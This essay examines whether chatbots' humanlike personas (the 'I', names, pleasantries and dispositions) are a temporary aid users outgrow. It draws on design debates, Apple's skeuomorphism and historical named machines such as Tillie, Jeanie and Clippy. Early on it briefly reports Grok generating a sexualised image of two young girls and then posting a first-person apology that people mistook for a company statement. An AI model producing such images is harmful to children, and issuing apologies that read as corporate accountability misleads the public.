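# Humanlike Chatbot Personas: A Temporary Aid for New Users or a Lasting Feature?

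## The case for retiring the humanlike persona

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are trained on a vast body of human writing to predict text. All three call themselves "I", go by a name and keep a fairly steady manner across conversations, and this consistent character is known as a persona. Some designers regard the persona as a temporary aid that helped people approach an unfamiliar technology and that makers should now remove. Others think it is part of how the models work, or of what people want from them.

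In 2023 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objected to this reply from ChatGPT: "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." As Hill (2025) recounts in the New York Times article *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use 'I'?*, he suggested an impersonal version, which would tell the user that GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, "has been designed by OpenAI" not to answer requests of that kind. Shneiderman's version replaces the apologetic speaker with a product and the company that decided what it would do, so a user who objects knows where to complain.

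The question of responsibility came up again in December 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated a sexualised image of two young girls. A user then asked it for a "heartfelt apology", and Grok's account on X posted one in the first person, signed with its name. People apparently took the post for a company statement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, although it was only the output of the user's prompt.

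Anthropomorphism occurs when a user attributes human qualities to something that is not human. Humanlike design occurs when a maker chooses features that resemble a person. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes what people perceive from what a system displays. Either can occur without the other. In *Artificial Intimacy*, Cooperman (2026) says she has named every car she ever drove, without needing any encouragement from the car makers, while a ChatGPT user may read "I" many times a day and treat it as only grammar.

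A mental model is a user's working idea of what a system is, what it can do and why it behaves as it does. A scaffold is a support that helps a learner at first and is removed as the learner gains competence, like training wheels. Calling the persona a scaffold means claiming that it gives newcomers a usable mental model and becomes unnecessary once they have a better one.

### What there is to retire

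A persona has three layers: presentation, language and dispositions. "Retire it" means something different for each.

Presentation covers the name, face, voice and chat window. General-purpose assistants already have few humanlike features of this kind. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini carry no cues of gender or age, and connects their success to research in which several users of productivity tools thought a humanlike appearance unnecessary. Much of what remains is in the chat window. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) traces the window's features to messaging apps: the turn-taking, the text that streams in as if someone were speaking, and the blinking dots that make computation look like reflection. Developers can redesign all of this presentation without changing the model.

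Humanlike language includes "I", pleasantries and claimed feelings. When Hill's eight-year-old daughter asked ChatGPT for its favourite food, it chose pizza, partly because it is "perfect for sharing with friends". Claude and Gemini began their answers to the same question with the caveat that they had no actual experience of food. Makers evidently have some control over how humanlike the language is, but they don't choose all of it. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, distinguish cues that developers add deliberately, such as a name or a human voice, from those that arise from training on text in which people describe their own lives. Developers can delete a name, but they have to train or instruct a model not to talk like a person.

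A model's dispositions are the stable values and judgement that determine what it refuses and when it objects. Shneiderman's reworded refusal doesn't change them, since the model still declines the request. Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told Hill that a more tool-like Claude might fail to push back on dangerous requests. Her concern is about dispositions and has little to do with whether the model apologises.

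Calls to retire the humanlike persona vary in scope. In *Begin maar eens met het verbieden van AI-chatbots*, a column for the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, Hermans (2026) wants to ban chatbots that present themselves as an "I". Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* extends the demand from language to how robots look and sound. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) goes furthest and calls for more AI systems that do not converse at all.

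### The exchange between Shneiderman and Muller

*Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), which catalogues ways to make text systems less humanlike, includes advice that Shneiderman gave in 1993, before today's chatbots existed. He recommended dropping first-person pronouns, addressing the user as "you" or using no pronoun at all, and describing computers with verbs such as "process", "store" and "retrieve" instead of "think" and "understand". He argued that anthropomorphism can produce deception, anxiety and confusion.

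Thirty years later he debated the matter with Michael Muller, another researcher in human-computer interaction, in a 2023 exchange they published as *On AI Anthropomorphism*. Shneiderman allowed that humanlike phrasing is understandable as an "initial design" for AI systems, but argued that designers who get past that stage can make better use of computers' strengths, such as huge databases, superhuman sensors and screens dense with visual information. He cited Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology, who saw early designs that copied humans or animals as an obstacle to overcome.

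This is a claim about designers, who begin by copying a person and then learn what the new material allows. Whether users need the copy is a separate question, which Shneiderman addressed in a story he told Hill in 2025. Customers were once apprehensive about taking money from machines, so some banks gave their cash machines human characters, such as Tillie the All-Time Teller. By his account, the characters did not survive because people turned out not to need them. In this story the public does the learning, and it may not learn at the same pace as designers. A designer who is bored with conversation may have customers who still rely on it.

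Muller agreed that language models have no minds, but he thought they have a social presence. He saw this presence as a matter of degree, with dogs as his main comparison, and thought an interface may reasonably say "I" because the style seems to work for people. He treated systems that pretend to be human to fool people as a separate concern and said he would support strict regulation of them. He also disagreed about why earlier chatbots had failed. They matched each request to a fixed set of intents, often badly, and Muller suspected that people had rejected this poor service rather than the use of "I". By his account, his team's Programmer's Assistant, a personified coding helper that ran on a language model, confused none of its users, who saw it as a very helpful "smart toaster".

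The remark about poor service weakens any argument from abandoned characters, including the bank machines, because a clumsy system with a persona may fail because of its clumsiness rather than its persona. To separate the causes, a researcher has to compare equally capable systems with and without the persona. The Programmer's Assistant is weaker evidence because Muller was reporting on his own team's prototype, and because people who use a coding tool are more likely than most to know what software is. A child who asks a chatbot about pizza is a harder test. People can also know that a system is a machine and still trust it too much.

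*On AI Anthropomorphism* also observes that most users do not notice whether an interface uses "I" or "you", although some strongly dislike "I" and some strongly like "you". This should trouble both sides. If it is right, makers would lose little by dropping "I", and little would change for most people.

### Five premises

Pieced together from Shneiderman's remarks and those of other critics, the retirement argument runs as follows:

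1. The persona helps newcomers.
2. With use, people learn what the system is.
3. From then on the persona costs them more than it gives.
4. Makers can remove it without losing anything that users need.
5. Nothing else holds it in place.

The persona's early usefulness is the least contested of these. A successful metaphor can give users a clear mental model of something new and complex, as So and colleagues accept even though they want interfaces to stress the differences between people and machines. UX Magazine's *The 4 Degrees of Anthropomorphism of Generative AI* describes a study participant who told ChatGPT to act as a senior project manager before asking it for a presentation outline. The article likens this to skeuomorphism, which means copying features from a familiar object so that users can apply what they already know. But the participant, not OpenAI, made up that role, and a maker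 cannot retire every persona if users bring their own.

Whether learning what a chatbot is makes people anthropomorphise it less depends on why they do so in the first place. Akbulut and colleagues draw on a psychological theory from Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo in which people are motivated both by a wish to make sense of things they do not understand and by a need for connection. Learning what a chatbot is should weaken the first motive but has no obvious effect on the second. The premise might therefore hold for someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets but not for someone who talks to it for company in the evenings. If critics are right that chatbots are not sentient, many US adults still had something to learn in 2024. In a Sentience Institute survey that Elgan (2026) cites in *How to dehumanize AI chatbots*, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed and another 38% were not sure.

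One cost Hill mentions is that users in some research gave more credence to information from systems that present as humanlike. Another cost, according to So and colleagues, builds up over time, as cues that win trust early on "snowball into false beliefs" about personhood at moments when a user is vulnerable. This is a more serious problem than the view of the persona as a temporary aid requires, because the same cues produce both the early help and the later harm. The Current Affairs article sees no benefit at all in letting AI appear human, which would make the persona a mistake from the start.

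Askell's worry about dispositions gives reason to doubt that makers can remove the persona without loss. It is a weaker objection to replacing the chat window or dropping the pronoun "I", unless the persona's layers turn out to depend on one another inside the model.

The claim that nothing else keeps the persona in use matters for predicting whether makers will drop it, not for deciding whether they should. A critic can think they should and still expect them not to. Lionel Robert, a professor of information and robotics at the University of Michigan, told Hill that a company whose robot tells jokes and smiles will beat one whose robot is plain, and that users' dependence is "good for business". Anyone who accepts this has reason to want a law, as Hermans does, because companies won't drop the persona on their own.

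### What to expect of a scaffold

Researchers can test the claim that the humanlike persona is a scaffold. If it is, the persona's benefit to a user should outweigh its drawbacks at first, then shrink as the person uses the system more, until the drawbacks outweigh the benefit. The benefit here is how much better the person does with the persona than with an equally capable system that lacks it. The drawbacks could include misplaced trust or time spent reading pleasantries.

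Novices should therefore gain more from the persona than experienced users do, and each person's gain should shrink with use. After the crossing point, removing the persona might irritate users for a few days, but it should not have a lasting effect on what they can do with the system or their willingness to use it. Comparing novices with experienced users is the easiest of these tests to run, but its results are also the easiest to misread, because people who disliked the persona may have quit before they became experienced. Studies that follow the same users over months are better, provided they track who drops out.

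Other explanations of the persona's effects imply different curves. If the persona meets a wish for company, its benefit (B) should hold steady or rise. If the model's good judgement depends on the persona, removing it should hurt new and experienced users about equally. Users may also habituate to the persona, responding to it less with repeated exposure. B and the persona's downsides (C) may then sink towards zero together, and nobody would gain much from removing it. The argument for retirement therefore requires C to stay high while B falls.

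Individual users reach the crossing point at different times. New users arrive all the time, so evidence that veterans have outgrown the persona would favour withdrawing it user by user. This is already partly possible for the language layer. Hill reports that by December 2025 ChatGPT's users could choose among seven styles, ranging from "enthusiastic" to "concise and plain", and Elgan recommends instructing chatbots to stop presenting themselves as people. Retiring the persona for everyone would require the public to be familiar enough with chatbots for newcomers to start without its help. Even after the persona is withdrawn, users might keep the mental model that came with it, since research cited by So and colleagues found that first impressions of an AI system guided the whole experience that followed.

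### Turkle on empathy and the first person

Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has studied people's relationships with computers for decades, has given two accounts of where the harm lies. In Hill's article of December 2025, she said the problem was that companies design chatbots to perform empathy, which draws some people into deep emotional engagement with a machine, and not that chatbots use "I". On that view, Shneiderman's rewording would not solve the problem, because "That sounds exhausting, and you deserve better" performs empathy without an "I", while "I found three flights before noon" is harmless.

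*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support for treating first-person pronouns separately from other humanlike behaviours. In GPT-4o's conversations with simulated users, first-person pronouns were far more frequent than the model's other signs of personhood, so the researchers also presented results without them in case they obscured more important behaviours. When pronouns were counted separately, relationship-building was the most common of four broad categories, ahead of claims to internal states.

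During 2026 Turkle made the first-person pronoun central to her criticism of chatbots. Cooperman, writing in August, quotes her new book, also called *Artificial Intimacy*: "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception". In October she told Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, that the first person is "the original sin of chatbots", because there is nobody there who cares about the user. In the book she still attributes the most harm to chatbots "optimized for empathy and engagement". The two positions are compatible if "I" suggests someone who might care and the performed empathy then makes the care seem real. They do suggest different remedies, since a maker can stop a chatbot from saying "I" without making its conversation less warm.

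Turkle also doubts that people give up the support once they have finished with it. *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn't Get to Say 'I' or 'Me'*, from MIT News, summarises a Wired interview of October 2026 in which she called it a "myth" that people use chatbots to practise for conversations with a boss or a lover. Amid total acceptance, she said, talking to the chatbot "becomes the endgame". She was discussing how people learn to deal with other people, not how they learn to use software, but the objection is similar in both cases because learners who like the support may stop wanting to do without it. Her evidence comes from interviews, which can show that this happens to some people but not how often.

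### Three outcomes

Makers could remove the persona, in one layer or several, and users would carry on. The persona could also become a dead metaphor, a comparison so familiar that people use it without thinking of its source, as they do with the "desktop" of a computer. Chatbots would still say "I", but nobody would take it literally. Or the persona could stay and continue to influence trust, attachment and behaviour, however long people have lived with it. The outcome may also differ between layers, so a chatbot might lose its pleasantries but keep its judgement.

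A chatbot's humanlike wording may be a dead metaphor or may have a lasting social effect. The wording looks the same either way, and asking users will not reliably show which it is. Akbulut and colleagues recall the experiments behind the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, in which participants applied norms of politeness to computers even though they knew they were dealing with machines. Someone may sincerely report that the "I" means nothing and still be swayed by it. Researchers therefore have to observe whom people believe, what they disclose, and how they react when the character changes.

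Familiarity with a metaphor is poor evidence that it is harmless. The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, quoted by So and colleagues, observes that when people forget that a metaphor is a metaphor, they may take it literally. This isn't a danger with the computer desktop, since no one mistakes a screen for a desk. But a person who forgets that a chatbot's "I" is a comparison to a human speaker may also forget that the chatbot differs from one.

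The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins described something close to this in May 2026. After long conversations with Claude, which he renamed Claudia, he wrote, "I totally forget that they are machines", and said he kept any doubts about its consciousness to himself for fear of hurting its feelings. Dawkins is one man, and an unusually articulate one, but he did not lack information about what the system was. Gleick notes in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* that Dawkins follows the philosophical literature on consciousness and certainly knew he was uploading text to a company's servers.

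## How familiar-looking designs disappear, persist or return

If the humanlike persona is a temporary aid, earlier technology should offer examples of similar aids that designers later removed. Bert Brautigam proposes one in *The New Skeuomorphism is in Your Voice Assistant*. Screens once imitated physical surfaces and glossy buttons, and designers removed the imitation after people became familiar with screens. He expects voice assistants to lose their human manner in the same way. His prediction depends on why designers removed the earlier imitations and whether talking like a person is the same kind of imitation.

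### Skeuomorphs and borrowed knowledge

Henry Colley March introduced the word "skeuomorph" in 1889, from the Greek words for "tool or container" and "shape." He used it for ornament that came from how people had once built an object. For instance, potters who copied metal vessels sometimes added clay pellets where the originals had rivets, though the pellets held nothing together. Designers now use the word for any feature that is copied from an older object but no longer does its original job, such as the binding on an on-screen calendar. The usability researcher Don Norman, quoted in *Embodied Conversational Interface Agents*, defines it in nearly the same way.

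A feature that loses its original function can gain another. On the Murray Islands, in the Torres Strait between Australia and New Guinea, engaged women used to wear turtle-shell fish-hooks down their backs. Carvers probably broadened these hooks to make room for decoration until they were useless for fishing, but the hooks remained part of an engaged woman's dress. Anyone who claims that a chatbot's humanlike features serve no function has to rule out that they have gained a new one in the same way.

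Interfaces usually copy old objects so that people can use what they already know. *Metaphor in UX Design* (Nielsen, 2025) describes this as a mapping from a familiar source to an unfamiliar target. A shopper knows that a supermarket cart holds goods she hasn't paid for, that she can put things back, and that she pays at the end. When online shops were new, the word "cart" let her predict all of this without instructions. The mapping works because the online cart has the same role in shopping, and a picture of a wire basket adds little. Nielsen makes the same point about the computer desktop, which helps because it organises documents as a desk does, whether or not it looks like wood.

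By that standard, texture and metaphor are different. A cart icon shows the shopper what she can do next, while stitched leather at the top of a calendar only identifies it as a calendar, which is already clear from the dates.

Apple put great faith in metaphor. Erickson (1990), who worked there, reports in *Working with Interface Metaphors* that someone called it "the holy grail at Apple", and he agrees. The best-known challenge came from Don Gentner and Jakob Nielsen, then at the software company SunSoft. They argued against Apple's design principles in a 1995 conference debate, for which they wrote *The Anti-Mac* (Gentner and Nielsen, 1995), an abstract of their position. Norman, at Apple by then, was one of those who defended the principles.

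*The Anti-Mac Interface* (Gentner and Nielsen, 1996) uses the typewriter to show how knowledge of a familiar tool can mislead people using a new one. Someone who learns that a word processor is like a typewriter won't look for the replace command, because typewriters had none. They may wrongly expect to be able to fill in a form that came in the post, as they could on a typewriter. They may also misjudge spaces and tabs, which the two machines treat differently.

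Designs modeled on a person can mislead users in similar ways. Someone who treats a chatbot as a colleague may not think of asking for twenty versions of a paragraph, because a colleague would object. She may take an apology to mean that somebody will take responsibility for the mistake, as people apparently did with Grok's apology. She may also be wrong to interpret a chatbot's confident tone as she would a colleague's.

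Metaphors can mislead designers too. Gentner and Nielsen describe a 1901 farm tractor that its makers fitted with reins because farmers already knew how to drive a horse. The driver pulled on one rein to turn and on both to stop, and pulled harder to reverse. Carmakers later developed controls that were not modeled on driving a horse. Gentner and Nielsen admitted to a similar mistake. They had presented 300 megabytes of Sun's manuals as a set of books and, because they followed that metaphor, did not let users reorder chapters by relevance after a search.

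They also suggested that a computer could start with a lot of feedback and reduce it over time, much as a supervisor asks a new employee for detailed progress reports and then for fewer as confidence grows. This is close to what a scaffold should do, because the feedback decreases as the individual user gains experience.

### Apple drops the leather

The header of Apple's Calendar app once looked like stitched leather, its Notes app like a yellow legal pad, and its Game Center like the green felt of a casino table. In June 2013 Apple announced iOS 7, which removed most of these real-world cues (Liedtke, 2013). Unlike Gentner and Nielsen's supervisor, Apple made the change for novices and experienced users at the same time.

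Jony Ive, who led the redesign, gave an explanation close to the scaffold view. In an interview excerpted in Engadget's *Jony Ive, Craig Federighi chat with USA Today* (2013), he said that "people had already become comfortable with touching glass" and did not need physical buttons. His colleague Craig Federighi gave a different reason in the same interview. He said the old shadows had been "a great way to distract from the limitations of the display", and that sharper screens and faster graphics chips had made them unnecessary (quoted in Gruber, 2013).

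A third explanation is taste and company politics. Dezeen's *Apple unveils iOS 7 software designed by Jonathan Ive* notes that the new look brought Apple's software closer to the minimal style Ive had made famous in its hardware. Ive had recently taken charge of software design too, and he had already made it known within Apple that he disliked the ornament. Scott Forstall, the senior executive who had most vocally supported the old style, had left the company. In Apple's launch announcement (2013), Ive praised the beauty of simplicity and did not present the new look as a response to what users had learned.

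Of these explanations, only Ive's remark about touching glass supports the idea that users had outgrown the old design, and he was promoting his own work. People might need raised, shaded buttons less once they are used to touchscreens, because the shading shows them where to press. But the leather never showed anyone where to press, so growing used to touchscreens wouldn't explain its removal. Nielsen objects that such textures took up space and lowered contrast, which would have been true from the first day. He is kinder to the wooden bookshelf that displayed e-books, calling it a "transitional aid" that soon became clutter.

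Removing useful cues along with useless ones may have made interfaces harder to use. Norman and Bruce Tognazzini, another designer of the early Mac interface, later argued that iOS had largely or completely lost several basic principles. According to 9to5Mac's summary of their essay, one was discoverability, meaning that people can see what actions are possible. Their list also included the ability to undo a mistake, so flat graphics can be only part of their objection.

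Comparisons of textured and flat design give limited support to the idea that users outgrow familiar-looking designs. Older people tend to prefer textured designs, while people who grew up with computers tend to prefer flat ones. But many older users will have had years of practice with screens, so if experience made people stop wanting textures, they should have stopped too. The pattern looks more like a difference between generations than a change within each person. If an aid disappeared because of such a generational shift, many of its existing users would still want it.

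Users' preferences are also a poor guide to their performance. Younger people can still understand the textured cues, and some evidence suggests that people recognise textured icons more easily and so navigate faster. If so, some users who were glad to lose the old look may have worked a little more slowly without it. Comparing the iPhone before and after iOS 7 can't test the scaffold claim, because Apple redesigned all of its apps at once.

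### The folder and the floppy disk

Other borrowed designs have stayed. Nielsen observes that the online shopping cart has almost stopped being a metaphor, because people now think "this is my cart" without comparing the web page to a supermarket. The desktop, folder and menu have become dead metaphors in the same way. He considers this a success because people who learn a convention in one program can use it in the next.

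The floppy-disk icon still means "save" even though floppy disks have largely disappeared. Someone who has never handled one can't draw on any knowledge of the disk, so she learns the icon as an arbitrary sign, like a letter of the alphabet. The icon survives because so many people know it. Replacing it with something more logical would make all of them learn a new sign for very little gain. The folder icon is easier to justify because an on-screen folder still holds documents and keeps them apart from others, as a cardboard one did.

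A designer may therefore keep a feature long after its first purpose has gone, simply because removing it would be more trouble than it is worth. A chatbot's "I" could persist for the same reason, and its survival would then be little evidence that users still needed a humanlike speaker, just as the floppy disk icon is no evidence that anyone needs floppy disks.

A dead metaphor can also keep shaping what software does. The Macintosh stored deleted files separately for the hard disk and each floppy disk, but showed a single trash can because several might have confused people. As Gentner and Nielsen point out, a user who emptied the trash to make room on a floppy also destroyed the deleted files on the hard disk. This happened whether or not the user had a real wastebasket in mind, because the designers had built its limits into the system. Chatbot users could similarly stop taking the persona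 literally and still have to work within whatever its makers had built around the idea of a single speaker.

### Liquid Glass

In June 2025 Apple partly returned to imitating materials when it announced Liquid Glass, a translucent on-screen material that "behaves like glass in the real world" (Apple, 2025). It bends and reflects what lies around it, and highlights move across it as the device moves. Design Milk's *Apple returns to a layered software design with Liquid Glass interface* calls this a middle ground, with depth but without fully returning to imitations of analogue objects. The change from the 2013 design was smaller than it may appear, because iOS 7 already had translucent panels. In *Apple’s Magic Curtain*, Ive praises those panels for keeping the user's place visible in the background.

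Liquid Glass is a skeuomorph only in a loose sense. It copies the look of a material, but no older device had liquid glass toolbars that people had already learned to use. Apple promoted it for drawing attention to content and for being "delightful", and neither benefit depends on the user being a beginner.

Apple's 2025 redesign casts doubt on two of the explanations for iOS 7. In 2013 Federighi said that better screens and graphics chips had allowed Apple to drop its shadows. In 2025 Apple said that advances in hardware and graphics had allowed it to add reflections. Better hardware made both changes possible, so it can't explain why Apple chose one direction and later the other. Users' familiarity with touchscreens can't explain the reversal either, because iPhone owners still knew how to use them in 2025. Taste probably accounts for more of the original change than Apple's two executives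 suggested, although the company could have had different reasons each time.

Many users hated Apple's new Liquid Glass material. In *iOS 27 fixes Liquid Glass, and not just with a slider*, Lovejoy (2026), who liked the material, calls its first version very bad because text on a button could overlap text in the content beneath, making both extremely hard to read. Lovejoy recounts that Apple first added a toggle and then, in iOS 27, a slider that can effectively switch the effect off. Apple kept the material, however, and MacRumors' *Here's How Liquid Glass Is Changing in iOS 27* (2026) reports that it also updated its developer tool so that icons could be built from several layers of Liquid Glass. The slider lets Apple keep a disputed feature without deciding who needs it, and letting users choose ChatGPT's conversational style does something similar for OpenAI.

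### Does the persona fit the definition?

Writers drew the comparison with skeuomorphs years before ChatGPT. Dubroy (2016) called "Conversational UI" the new skeuomorphism and complained that interface designers understand metaphor "at the shallowest possible level". He thought the back-and-forth exchange of words was probably the least interesting thing about a conversation. *Embodied Conversational Interface Agents* applies the term to software characters with bodies, such as animated guides.

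Brautigam's argument is more careful than its title suggests. He expects people to keep talking to machines, but he thinks voice assistants will stop literally imitating human beings. On-screen buttons changed in the same way, in that they still refer to physical switches but no longer have to look like them.

Christmann's *A New Twist on Two Old Morphisms* distinguishes skeuomorphism in conversation from anthropomorphism. His example of skeuomorphism is a telephone banking system that lists what the caller may say, confirms what it heard and asks again. Designers can remove these steps as callers become familiar with the technology. He sees humanlike warmth as a way to build trust, which designers should use with care, and he does not expect familiarity to make it unnecessary. Christmann works for a company that sells conversational software, which gives him a reason to see lasting value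 in humanlike warmth. Still, his distinction matches the one that Akbulut and colleagues draw on, between wanting to make sense of a machine and wanting connection.

Conversation itself is not a skeuomorph, because removing it from a chatbot would leave users with no way to say what they want unless the developer built another. Apple's calendar, by contrast, works the same without its leather. Gentner and Nielsen were hostile to metaphor in interfaces but wanted more language in them. They argued that users can point only to things on the screen, whereas a sentence can refer to something that does not exist yet, as in a request to be told when a message from Emily arrives. Dubroy later called their point about the central role of language "especially pertinent right now".

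An interface can use language without having a persona, however. Search boxes and command lines accept typed words but don't refer to themselves as "I". The persona's features therefore need separate tests, and the results differ even within a layer.

| Feature | Its job between people | Its job in a chatbot | Skeuomorph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Shows attention and mood | Little that text or a status light could not do | Largely |
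| Blinking dots | Show that someone is typing | Show that the system is working | No |
| Name | Tells people apart | Tells products apart | No |
| "I" | Marks who is speaking or acting | Marks what the system did, though other wording can do this | Partly |
| Claimed feelings | Report how someone feels | None, if the system feels nothing | Yes, on that assumption |
| Pleasantries | Smooth relations | Depends on how users respond | Disputed |
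| Values and judgement | Govern what a person will agree to do | Govern what the system will agree to do | No |

The analogy fails most clearly for dispositions, because a chatbot's refusals can't be removed like decoration. Nielsen's lists of good and bad metaphors support this view. He counts the software "agent" among the successes, because handing a task to a program resembles handing it to a secretary, and puts animated helpers such as Microsoft's Clippy among the failures. Users can rely on the structure that delegation provides, but a cartoon face leads them to expect abilities the program lacks.

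Pleasantries are harder to classify. A leather cover protected paper, but on a screen it can't, however users respond to it. An apology is partly meant to calm someone down, and a chatbot's apology serves that purpose if it calms the user, even if nobody is sorry. *Embodied Conversational Interface Agents* cites research in which humanlike characters increased learners' motivation and eased users' frustration, so even a face may serve a similar purpose. Calling such features skeuomorphs assumes that people have stopped responding to them, which is in dispute. If people do respond, a critic can still object that the features are too effective.

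The analogy has another weakness. *Embodied Conversational Interface Agents* identifies human social interaction as the "old or outdated technology" that these characters represent, but people still talk to one another, whereas they have stopped using floppy disks. People can stop noticing a metaphor even when its source is still familiar. Restaurants still have menus, yet hardly anyone thinks of one when opening the File menu. But nothing the File menu does resembles a restaurant, whereas a chatbot produces a new reply each time that could have come from a person.

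## Named machines before language models

The argument for retiring humanlike personas relies on Shneiderman's story about cash machines with human characters, such as Tillie the All-Time Teller. "They don't survive," he told Hill. But Tillie's fate is less clear than he suggests, and a chatbot now has the name of a rival machine, Jeanie.

### Tillie

The First National Bank of Atlanta launched Tillie, an automated teller machine, in 1974. Customers were used to chatting with a pleasant teller, and the bank worried that its machine would seem cold and difficult to use (Skinner, 2014). It put a smiling blonde's face on the front and, according to Gibson's *Back to the future* (2002), painted the machines red because the colour seemed warm. An actress made live appearances as Tillie (Computer History Museum, *Mainframes in Daily Life*). Decades later, the wife of an Atlanta columnist was still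 singing the jingle, "I'm Tillie the All-Time Teller. I work for First National Bank" (Kempner, *50 years later, ATMs try not to show their age*, 2017).

Within weeks people in Atlanta were calling every cash machine a "Tillie", according to *An Odd Tale of Digital Assistants* (2024), and banks elsewhere, apparently including one in Texas and one in Florida, licensed the character. Wells Fargo, which eventually absorbed the Atlanta bank, ranks Tillie among the most successful early marketing programmes for cash machines in its history *Dispensing money like magic*.

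Tillie was popular, but the character may not have taught anyone to use the machine. Customers also took to Wells Fargo's machines, which had impersonal names, first "Self Serv Teller" and later "Express Stop". The bank had 208 Express Stops in California by 1981. Some banks also posted employees beside the machines to demonstrate them. Docutel, an early manufacturer, found in its market research that people cared more about speed and convenience than personal attention, as Belcher reports in *Suction cups, blue Beetles, and other early ATM tales* (2003). Tillie may well have reassured nervous customers, but nobody compared the same machine with and without her face.

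It is also unclear when or why the bank withdrew Tillie. Wells Fargo and the Computer History Museum both celebrate the character but give no date or reason for its disappearance. Belcher wrote in 2003 that the First National Bank of Atlanta was still using it, which would mean a run of almost thirty years. But by then the bank no longer had that name. It had merged with Wachovia, a North Carolina company, in December 1985, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *First National Bank of Atlanta*. Derdak, in *Wachovia Bank of Georgia, N.A.*, adds that it took Wachovia's name and logo around 1993, after the two had combined their operations. A character who sang that she worked for First National Bank would have been awkward to keep. The merger is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed reason for Tillie's disappearance, and it is unrelated to what customers had learned.

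Shneiderman has given different accounts of these characters. His 1997 paper *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* listed bank terminals among the places where humanlike computers had been "unsuccessful". In a Forbes interview at about that time, he said a "chatty bank" may seem cute on the first encounter but is an annoying distraction by the second. Neither remark allows that the characters ever helped. In his 2025 account, they were a temporary aid that customers outgrew. That account fits better with Tillie's popularity, but it still needs evidence that the bank dropped Tillie because customers had grown confident.

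### Jeanie

Jeanie was a network of cash machines shared by four financial institutions in Cincinnati, including Fifth Third Bank. Gibson describes it as a response to Tillie. Fifth Third's *Say hello to Jeanie* dates the network to 1977. IBM's *The ATM* gives 1972, but dates a photograph of the launch to 1977. The later year is more likely, since Jeanie was a response to Tillie and Tillie did not appear until 1974.

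Jeanie's machines originally had a painted face too. By 2002 the bank had dropped the face but kept the name and the red color, so customers could still tell which machines would take their cards.

In May 2020 Fifth Third gave the name Jeanie to a chatbot in its mobile app. According to Fifth Third, the first version relied on a preset menu and limited automation, and recognised only about 25% of customers' requests. After the bank rebuilt it, that figure rose to 90%. The new version also had more personality. Customers could tell Jeanie they loved her, or ask how she got her name and hear that she had evolved from the cash machines of 1977 and was now "older, wiser".

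The persona had been reduced to a name on a push-button machine, but it became a fuller character again when customers could type to it. Perhaps this is because buttons leave a character with little to do, whereas a conversation has to be written in some style. But this is one bank, and there are other explanations. Fifth Third already owned a name that local customers knew, and Siri and Amazon's Alexa had made named assistants fashionable by 2020. Customers were also as new to banking by chatbot in 2020 as they had been to cash machines in 1977, so someone who sees the persona as a temporary aid could say that a new technology needed a new one.

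That last explanation implies that Jeanie's personality should fade as customers get used to the chatbot. So far, Fifth Third has added to it. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since a few playful replies cost the bank very little and may not reflect customer demand.

Citibank's cash machines complicate the contrast between buttons and language. In 1989 their designers had them greet customers with "How may I help you?" The People's Graphic Design Archive's *Citibank ATM interactive design* presents this phrase as a new, human-centred way of dealing with a computer. Cash machines were no longer a novelty by then. The designers added humanlike language to a machine that could not hold a conversation, without giving it a face or a character.

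### Bob, Clippy, Jeeves and the rest

Software companies created characters of their own. Microsoft Bob put cartoon guides in a cartoon house to help people use a home computer. Clippy, an animated paperclip, offered advice in Microsoft Office. Jeeves was the butler of the search engine Ask Jeeves, and Anna answered shoppers' questions on IKEA's website. Cortana was Microsoft's rival to Apple's voice assistant, Siri.

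| Character | Launch | Withdrawal | Reason | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Bob | 1995 | 1996 | Poor sales and reviews | Poor performance |
| Clippy | 1997 | Off by default from 2001; gone from Office 2007 | Users found it intrusive; Microsoft said Office had become too easy to need it | Poor performance; help no longer needed, on Microsoft's account |
| Jeeves | 1997 | 2006 | New owners rebranded the site as Ask.com, a general search engine | Business strategy |
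| Anna | Mid-2000s | 2016 | Unclear; reportedly its human manner invited silly questions | Probably poor performance |
| Cortana | 2014 | 2023, as a Windows app | Microsoft moved users to newer AI assistants | Business strategy |
| Siri | 2011, on the iPhone | Still in use | None | None |

Only a character that users had outgrown would support the view that humanlike personas are a temporary aid, and Clippy comes closest. When Microsoft switched Clippy off by default in 2001, it said in its publicity that Office XP was so easy to use that nobody needed the character any more. If so, the software had improved, but users had not necessarily learned anything. Microsoft also made this claim in an advertising campaign that made fun of Clippy, and it had a new version of Office to sell. People had complained from early on that Clippy interrupted them with advice they didn't want, which suggests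 that it was a poor aid for beginners rather than one they had outgrown.

Business decisions are even weaker evidence of what users had learned. Jeeves returned to the British version of the site in 2009, three years after his retirement, which is hard to explain if the public had outgrown the character. Microsoft replaced Cortana with Copilot, which has a less personal name but converses far more fluently. IKEA followed Anna with another named chatbot, Billie, in 2021. Microsoft and IKEA each gave up a particular character but kept, or returned to, conversational software.

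Siri is an exception to the claim that such characters don't survive. Susan Bennett, whose voice Apple used for the original American Siri, had earlier been the voice of Tillie. But a familiar name, like the floppy-disk icon, can last because replacing it would be a nuisance, so Siri's survival doesn't prove that people need a character.

### The failures people remember

Lists like this one tend to include characters people enjoyed hating. Clippy is famous because it was annoying, while few people outside Fifth Third's territory have heard of Jeanie. Anyone who reasons from the famous failures will overestimate how often characters fail.

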